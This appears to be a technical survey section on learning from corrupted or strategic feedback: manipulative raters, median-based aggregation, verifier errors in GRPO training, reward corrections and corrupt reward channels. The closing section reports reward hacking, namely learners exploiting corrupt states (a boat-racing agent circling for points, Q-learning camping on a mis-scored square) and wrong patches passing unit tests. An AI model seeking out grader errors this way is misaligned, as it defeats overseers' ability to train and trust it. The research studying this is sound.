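### Raters who want something

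A limit on the number of false labels helps little if one person supplies hundreds of them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who may misreport their preferences to get a policy they like better. The designer wants the policy with the highest average reward across all raters.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, adapted here to chatbots, one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Style A scores 1/2 on both. Style B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 3/4. But if the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's reported total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so B wins. The first rater then gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the second gets nothing. The researchers also prove that a single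 strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. But by a classic theorem about voting, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that with k raters, any strategyproof method gets at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or 20% with five raters.

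### A median across raters

Their alternative leaves raters a small incentive to misreport. It fits a separate reward to each rater's comparisons and takes the median of each feature's weight across the raters. Since each rater's weights are uncertain, it uses a range of plausible weights for each and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the medians those ranges allow.

Suppose the fitted weights that five raters place on warmth are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The table shows what happens when the fifth rater changes their report.

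| Fifth rater's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (honest) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 11.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| −10 | −1.1 | 1.0 |

The fifth rater can move the mean anywhere but can only move the median between 1.0 and 1.2. This rater wants more weight on warmth but can't raise the median, because any report above 1.2 leaves it at 1.2 and a lower report can only reduce it. If the fourth rater joins in, the two can move the median between 0.8 and 1.2. Three of the five raters together can set it to any value.

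This reasoning treats each feature as a separate vote, so it fails when the policy has to trade one feature off against another, as with styles A and B. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that a policy can adjust each feature independently. They prove that a rater can then gain at most about κ√(d/n) by misreporting, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, d is the number of features, and κ is large if those comparisons cover some possible policies poorly. Raters still have some incentive to misreport because errors in the fitted rewards can shift the median, but this incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

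### The cost when raters sincerely differ

A median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three raters give a feature a weight of 0.5 and two give it −2, the median is 0.5 and the mean is −0.5. A policy trained on the median will pursue the feature, although avoiding it would give a higher average reward. Even though all five raters are honest, using the median to protect against exaggeration prevents the two strong objections from affecting the result.

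The suboptimality bound for honest raters is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and coverage. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean. It shrinks with more raters but not with more comparisons from each. With ten features it is about 0.3 for 100 raters and 0.1 for 1,000. The proof relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of raters grows, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically. In a large population split 60 to 40 like the five raters above, the gap would never close.

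With 100 raters and ten features, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take about ten million comparisons per rater, ignoring constants. The factor of k remains even when all the raters agree.

### When few people rate each item

On a large platform, most items have only a handful of ratings. If a dishonest person is the only one to rate an item, the median is that person's rating. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits each voter's influence, so that removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L. F dishonest voters can then move a score by at most F × L. Co-author Lê-Nguyên Hoang belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare online videos and which has this shortage of ratings.

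Their basic tool is a regularised median, the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θᵢ|,

where the θᵢ are the scores that people gave the item. Each voter pulls z towards their score with a force of 1, as in an ordinary median, and the extra term pulls it back towards zero with a force of z/L. With L = 1, a single score of 1,000 gives the item a score of only 1. If nine honest people give it 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, the result is 5, and adding a score of 1,000 doesn't change it.

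This protection also weakens honest ratings when there are few of them. If two people both rate an item 5, its score is only 2, and it takes five such people to bring the score to 5. A smaller L gives more protection but requires more voters to reach the same score.

Allouah and colleagues also offer a way to recover the mean when enough people vote, so that strong feelings count again. Their method clips every score to a range around the regularised median, which widens with the number of voters, and then averages the results. If all the scores lie between −10 and 10 and L = 1, no score is clipped once there are 80 voters, so the result is exactly the mean.

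People also use rating scales differently, so their full method, Mehestan, first converts everyone's scores to a common scale. They prove that it recovers a preference ordering that all voters share, if each item has enough voters and every two voters have scored some of the same items, so that their scales can be compared. They conjecture that no method with bounded influence can guarantee the same for a preference that only a majority shares.

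### Several agents, several sources and rare disasters

Three papers from 2026 extend these guarantees. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers n agents, such as self-driving cars, whose rewards must all be learned from comparisons. It again uses trimmed likelihood against an attacker who can rewrite a fraction ε of the data. The error is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This gap is of order nε^(1−o(1)) when the data cover every feature direction, and n√ε when they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it. The methods for both cases take too long to compute in practice. A faster method achieves the √ε rate for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate the agents.

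Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets a label from each of M sources in every one of T episodes. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of ω over the run. The regret of their algorithm is of order

√(T/M) + ω,

and they prove that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithms. With T = 10,000, M = 25 and ω = 50, the bound is 70, but pooling all the labels as if they were correct can cost as much as 5,000. Quadrupling the number of sources only lowers the bound to 60, because all the sources may be wrong in the same way.

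Corruption matters more when the designer cares about rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its average return in the worst fraction α of its runs. An adversary may flip up to C labels over T episodes. Like He and colleagues in linear bandits, they give less weight to comparisons in unfamiliar directions, and their regret is of order

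(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ is now the smallest rate at which preference probabilities respond to differences in reward. A run in the worst fraction α can count 1/α times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and an adversary can concentrate the errors on such runs. For a designer who looks at the worst 5% of runs, the corruption term is therefore 20 times as large as for one who looks at the average, while the term for ordinary noise is only about 4.5 times as large.

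## How do grading errors affect the training of language models?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier issues the reward instead of human raters, but it also makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes and found that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Errors that the policy can't influence are easier to analyse and mostly slow learning down, although losses were large in some experiments.

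### How GRPO turns grades into updates

Most open reasoning models learn from verifiers through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G responses, and the verifier gives each one a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If four of eight responses pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO (for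 "done right") leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

### How errors scale the signal

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ⁺, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, the false-negative rate. Suppose also that nothing else about the response affects these probabilities. Such errors are called class-conditional. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

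J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If r\* is the reward that a perfect verifier would give, the average observed reward is ρ⁺ + J·r\*, where ρ⁺ is the false positive rate and J is 1 minus the false positive and false negative rates. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ρ⁺, so the average Dr. GRPO update is exactly J times what it would be without errors. With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.85. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than correct ones.

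GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. If a share p of the responses is correct, the verifier accepts a share q = ρ⁺ + Jp, and the standard deviation becomes √(q(1 − q)) instead of √(p(1 − p)). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the errors then scale the gradient by

J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)).

With the same error rates, this value is 0.85 when half the responses are correct but only 0.48 when 2% are. On a hard prompt, nearly all the rewards should be zero, so a few false positives add a lot of variance, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the whole signal.

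### How often do verifiers make mistakes?

The first two rows of the table come from work that Gupta and Joshi review, and the others come from El Mansouri and colleagues. MATH-500 contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and APPS is a programming benchmark.

| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
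| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, a reward model | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model | APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings, with four configurations of widely used checkers accepting from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer.

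Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code, because a small set of tests misses bugs. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software-repair tasks. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. But tests written by language models were often too strict. In one set of repair tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

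A grader's measured error rates depend on the responses used to measure them. El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code, and a policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's.

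### Errors that come in clusters

The derivation of J assumes that verdicts are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. If a checker can't parse the reference answer to a question, it may reject every correct response in the group. One study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt. At that correlation, averaging eight verdicts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect prompt difficulty. Without reference answers, the same verifier rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

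Adding judges helps less than one might hope. In another study, nine leading language models used as judges together gave about as much information as two independent judges would.

### Does noise change the speed or the destination?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO training on a single prompt as a bandit whose arms are different ways of answering. Let b be the probability of a wrong response, η the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong way to answer, b changes over time at the rate

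−η × (J/s) × b²(1 − b)².

If J is positive, b falls to zero however noisy the verifier is, so errors affect only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that a policy trained at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. If J is zero, b stays where it is on average, and if J is negative, b rises to one.

Their own formulas imply a longer delay near the end of training. With a perfect verifier, the error rate b eventually shrinks like 4/(ηt)², where t is the training time. With 10% false negatives and no false positives, it shrinks like 0.33/(ηt). Reaching a 0.1% error rate then takes about five times as long, although J is still 0.9. When nearly every response is correct, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the rare failures. False negatives keep the standard deviation near 0.3, which removes this magnification.

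To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python code and added random errors to the test results. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and the noisy runs had not caught up with clean training by then. According to Gupta and Joshi, clean training reached 20.8%. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, so J doesn't capture everything about the errors.

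### Flipping a whole group or a single response

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared random errors that occur at the same rate but are distributed differently. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and evaluated them on 90 other problems using correct tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a code block. In their main experiment, all test results for all responses in a group flipped together with probability p, and whether they flipped was drawn again each time the prompt came up.

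Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training and averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations with clean training. With p up to 20%, the average stayed within one point of that. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially from 40% upwards.

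The next table gives the final reward when 10% of results are wrong.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all responses in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all responses in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each test result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors in individual responses, although most of the noisy results come from only one or two runs.

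Flipping every reward in a group turns each r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, or 80% of it at p = 10%. Flipping 10% of rewards individually also gives J = 0.8, where J is the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect responses, but it can also change the standard deviation that advantages are divided by. If rewards are 0 or 1 and half the responses are correct, the standard deviation stays the same. If only 2% are correct, individual flips leave about 35% of the signal, by the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues, while whole-group flips still leave 80%.

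These results are probably weak evidence about a verifier with permanent blind spots, because the errors change every time a prompt is repeated. The penalty for missing code also stays correct under all the flips. Early responses often ran out of space before finishing, so some of the improvement under noise may come from learning to finish.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.869. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. With one run per judge, the experiment can't isolate the cause.

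### Why do the reported losses differ so much?

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the reward of each response independently and trained five small models with Dr. GRPO. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the results with a correction for the error rates.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
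| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

Losses ranged from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. Another model lost 27 points at the same J of 0.3.

Several differences help explain why these results are worse than those of Plesner and colleagues. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual rewards, which also did more damage in Plesner's experiments. They kept their runs to a fixed length, so a model that learned more slowly finished with lower accuracy. They also left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of each token (roughly, each word). Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the accuracy of the noisy run by about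 six points.

The runs also included a KL penalty, which can permanently lower the end point. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises E[r] − β·KL multiplies the starting odds of a correct response by exp(J/β). Starting from 20% correct with β = 0.5, a perfect verifier leads to 65% and a verifier with J = 0.5 leads to 40%. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors also lower the end point for GRPO with its standard-deviation normalisation. With a weak penalty, the effect is tiny. At β = 0.04, both verifiers in this example would lead to more than 99.9%, so a large loss would more likely come from stopping the run too early.

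Grading errors also affect some models more than others, for reasons that no formula here explains. In another study covered by the survey, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Results also seem to vary by chance between runs, since Llama-3.2-3B did better at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7, which is hard to explain otherwise.

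### Can a model learn from random rewards?

A verifier that grades at random has J = 0, so the average update should be zero. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen gained much less on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for these results.

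Clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, can favour what a model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. If an update can raise a probability by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% is unaffected because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics, so reinforcing that habit can improve its answers.

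Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The third explanation is that strong models write fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Its supporters calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in models other than Qwen.

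In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that none of these explanations is complete. They observed gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which contamination can't explain. They also trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different stages of its original training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. Since the responses were identical, their quality can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues attribute it to abilities that the later checkpoint already had but didn't use reliably.

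In one test, researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. One of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

These figures come from the luckiest runs. In the experiment with identical responses, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. When J = 0, a single run can still drift far by chance, so a large gain in one run does not contradict the theory, but the positive average is harder to explain.

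Random rewards also complicate the evidence on noisy verifiers, because some of a model's improvement under a poor verifier may be unrelated to the verdicts. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend a comparison run with random rewards, more than one family of models, and test problems published after the model.

### Correcting the reward

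If the designer knows both error rates, a backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − ρ⁺)/J.

If a grader accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.118 for an accepted response and −0.059 for a rejected one. A correct response then receives 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for flipped preference labels uses the same idea.

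Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied this error correction to reinforcement learning. Their method allows any number of reward levels and describes the errors with a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the learner sees level j when the true level is i. The corrected rewards are C⁻¹R, where R lists the true levels. With two levels, the determinant of C is J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so the correction doesn't exist when J is zero. In tests on five Atari games, they report that the correction raised the average score of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%.

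With more than two reward levels, errors can change which behaviour looks best. Suppose the learner always sees a reward of 1 correctly but sees a reward of 2 as 0 in 60% of cases. The better outcome averages only 0.8, so a learner that doesn't correct for the errors avoids it. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Narrower intervals lose less detail but give the designer a larger matrix to estimate.

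With rewards of 0 and 1, a positive J and constant error rates, the correction changes much less. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting ρ⁺ has no effect because the group mean shifts by the same amount, so the correction only multiplies by 1/J. This amounts to raising the learning rate and multiplying the KL penalty by J, which may explain why some corrected runs beat error-free training. At J = 0.7, for example, corrected training brought Llama-3.2-1B to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

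In ordinary GRPO the correction has no effect at all, because standardising the rewards cancels both the shift and the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its value for clean rewards. Training Qwen3-0.6B with real reward models, they report these accuracies on GSM8K:

| Reward model | GRPO | Reward correction only | Both corrections |
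|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

By the paper's argument, the first two columns report results for the same algorithm, yet they differ by 3.7 points in one row. The gains of about 2.7 points from both corrections are smaller than this difference. With Dr. GRPO and real reward models, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 6.7 points.

A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. One version gives accepted responses a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − ρ⁻). The average weight is then 0 for a correct response and −J for a wrong one, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates. The false-positive rate therefore affects only the size of the update. The designer can estimate ρ⁻ during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a second verifier. In a test where false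 negatives depended on the format of the answer, this kind of correction reached 31.2%, compared with 20.4% without it. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Where the corrections fail

Both corrections become difficult when J is small. At ρ⁺ = 0.4 and ρ⁻ = 0.5, the backward correction turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 6 and −4, so chance errors have much more effect. Estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence also takes more data, rising from about 3,500 correct and 3,500 wrong examples at J = 0.5 to about 88,000 of each at J = 0.1, according to the bound of El Mansouri and colleagues.

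More seriously, one pair of error rates may not describe every prompt. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and each matches the policy's most common mistake on that prompt. The verifier then rejects every correct response to those prompts and rewards the mistake, so J is negative there. J averaged over all prompts is still well above zero, and dividing every reward by that average enlarges all the updates, including those on the bad prompts, which still point the wrong way. When researchers built wrong references from a model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references worked.

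Nobody had tested either correction against exploitable errors by September 2026, according to Gupta and Joshi.

### Robust replacements for the group mean

GRPO's baseline is an average, which has a breakdown point of zero, so replacing it with a median seems natural. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) does this to address small group sizes rather than grading errors. With only two or four responses per prompt, the group mean is a poor estimate of the policy's average reward, so a response's advantage can have the wrong sign. MC-GRPO samples one extra response so that the group has a single middle value. It subtracts the median from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD) plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then leaves the median response, whose advantage is zero, out of the update.

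The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. The middle column is a control that also samples an extra response but keeps the mean.

| Responses used per prompt | GRPO | GRPO with an extra sample | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

The comparison at four responses is the clearest, because Kim gives two different sample counts for the MC-GRPO run with two responses. The gain with four was 2.2 to 2.7 points across all five combinations of model and dataset.

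None of these experiments added verifier errors. The method also behaves strangely when rewards are only 0 or 1. The mean of such a group lies between 0 and 1, so it never reverses the sign of an advantage. Reversals need at least three reward levels, such as the 0, 1.5 and 2 that Kim uses for GSM8K. When a group has an odd number of rewards, all 0 or 1, more than half of them equal the median, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by only a small constant. If that constant is 0.0001, a single accepted response among nine gets an advantage of 10,000. The version of MC-GRPO based on Dr. GRPO avoids this by not dividing, and gives the accepted response an advantage of 1 and the others 0.

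In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a version of median of means in which an estimate that gives less weight to distant values replaces each block's average. To test it, they trained pairs of language models that criticise each other's answers and added noise from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. On MATH-500, their method scored between 0 and 1.6 points higher than GRPO. The largest gain was on AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 22.5% to 32.5%.

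Li and colleagues still divide by the ordinary standard deviation, which limits the protection against outliers. Suppose a group has eight rewards, of which three are accurate 1s, four are accurate 0s, and one has been turned into 1,000 by noise. GRPO gives the outlier an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven about −0.38, so it penalises right and wrong answers almost equally. Using a robust centre of 0.5 makes the advantages positive for the accurate 1s and negative for the 0s. But the standard deviation is still about 331, so those advantages are only ±0.0015, while the outlier's is 3.02.

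### Rare successes look like errors

A false positive gives an incorrect response a reward of 1, the same as a correct response, whereas heavy-tailed noise produces values that no correct response would receive. If one response in a group of eight receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the policy has solved a hard problem for the first time or the verifier has made a mistake.

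On hard prompts, the responses a verifier accepts are more often wrong than correct. Suppose the policy succeeds 2% of the time, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Of 1,000 responses, 20 are correct, and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 27% of the accepted responses are correct. If the false-negative rate on hard prompts is 49%, as in the study of a verifier without reference answers, that share falls to 17%.

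With these rates, the verifier accepts nothing in 57% of groups of eight and exactly one response in another 33%. Most of what the policy learns from such prompts therefore comes from lone rewards, of which 27% are real successes and 73% are errors. Trimming the highest and lowest reward from each of these groups would leave six zeros and no signal, whether the lone reward was correct or not. Winsorizing would also remove the signal, because it would replace the lone reward with the nearest remaining value, which is 0. A median baseline keeps the lone reward, but if the advantage is still divided by the standard deviation, it increases from 2.65 to 3.02 for errors as well as successes.

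GRPO trains a model using how far each reward differs from the others in its group. On a hard prompt, the rare rewards contain all the information about how to succeed. The median would ignore them, just as it would ignore the earnings of an advert that makes $1,000 once in a thousand showings and $0 otherwise.

The plain average is more robust to grading errors than the 27% suggests. The verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, so a correct response is 18 times as likely to earn a reward. In a large group under Dr. GRPO, an accepted response gets an advantage of 0.933 and a rejected one gets −0.067. Over many samples, correct responses average +0.83 and wrong ones −0.02. Training sometimes reinforces a wrong response, but if the errors are random, it penalises similar responses often enough to outweigh this. If the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong response,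 training never penalises that kind, and averaging offers no protection.

To separate successes from errors, the designer needs information beyond the rewards, such as a second check of accepted responses. This adds little work on hard prompts because the first verifier accepts only about 7% of responses. If the second verifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 87% of the responses that pass both checks are correct. J falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81, because the second check also rejects some correct responses. But the share of the clean signal that GRPO keeps rises from 48% to 84%, because far fewer false positives inflate the standard deviation. These figures assume independent errors, but verifiers that share training data or a parser may accept the same wrong answers.

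## What if the policy can seek out the errors?

Suppose a verifier wrongly gives a score of 1.0 to 1% of a model's responses, which are worthless, and at most 0.9 to the rest. These errors hardly matter to someone estimating the model's average reward, because they raise the estimate by only 0.01. But the policy that maximises the observed reward produces only wrongly scored responses. Training towards that policy raises the share of corrupted rewards from 1% to 100%, and the true reward falls to zero. Even with mild optimisation, such as sampling 100 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, the chosen response is wrongly scored 63% of the time.

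Robust averaging can't help, because the verifier scores each bad response 1.0 every time, so the mean, median and trimmed mean are all 1.0.

### Errors that depend on behaviour

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this case. In a corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s. A learner in state s sees only

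r̂(s) = C_s(r(s)).

In a sound state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. Regret counts true rewards, which the learner never sees directly.

Because the errors occur in particular states, the learner's choices determine how many corrupted rewards it receives. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Another example comes from a real experiment with a boat-racing game. The learner circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored about 20% more than it could have by winning the race.

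### Why no learner can solve the general problem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror, every true reward r(s) becomes 1 − r(s), and the corruption function changes to compensate, so the observed rewards stay the same. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart and behaves identically in both. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The best possible total in the mirror is then t − m, so the learner's regrets in the two worlds are

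M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

These add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst policy, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

The household robot could disregard the reward it gets in the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the cake reward is the false one. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since it allows observed rewards to be unrelated to true ones. Robust estimation solves this problem by assuming a limit on the amount of corruption.

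### Two bad states can be enough

Limiting the number of errors helps much less when the policy can seek them out. Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the learner can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of 1/2 or more. If n states might be corrupt, two kinds of learner can still lose 1 − 1/n in reward per step in the long run, even if only two states are corrupt. For n = 100, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

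One of these learners maximises the observed reward, as Q-learning does. The other, a Bayesian learner, uses observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. After visiting every state, the Bayesian learner still has to choose the one that looks best. But with only two corrupt states, the same observations could come from a world where that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest.

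This is a worst-case result. If the learner's prior beliefs are accurate, no other learner does better on average, but it can't tell from the rewards alone whether it is in the bad case. The result also shows that choosing a maximum is much harder than estimating an average. Two corrupt states out of 100 can make the worst state look like the best, even though they can shift the average reward across states by at most 0.02.

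In one of the paper's experiments, a learner moves around a grid of 25 squares. Four goal squares each have a true reward of 0.9, each empty square has a true reward of 0.1, and one corrupt square has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square.

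### Feedback about a state from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only by visiting it. If the shower breaks the robot's sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the learner receives a reading about another, randomly chosen state. Whether the reading is corrupt depends on where the learner is at the time, not on which state the reading describes. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

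Suppose there are two states, A and B, and at most one is corrupt. The learner sees a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B from both states. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values must be right. With ordinary feedback, the learner would see A's reward only from A and B's only from B. Either value could then be wrong, so the true rewards could also be 0 for both or 1 for both.

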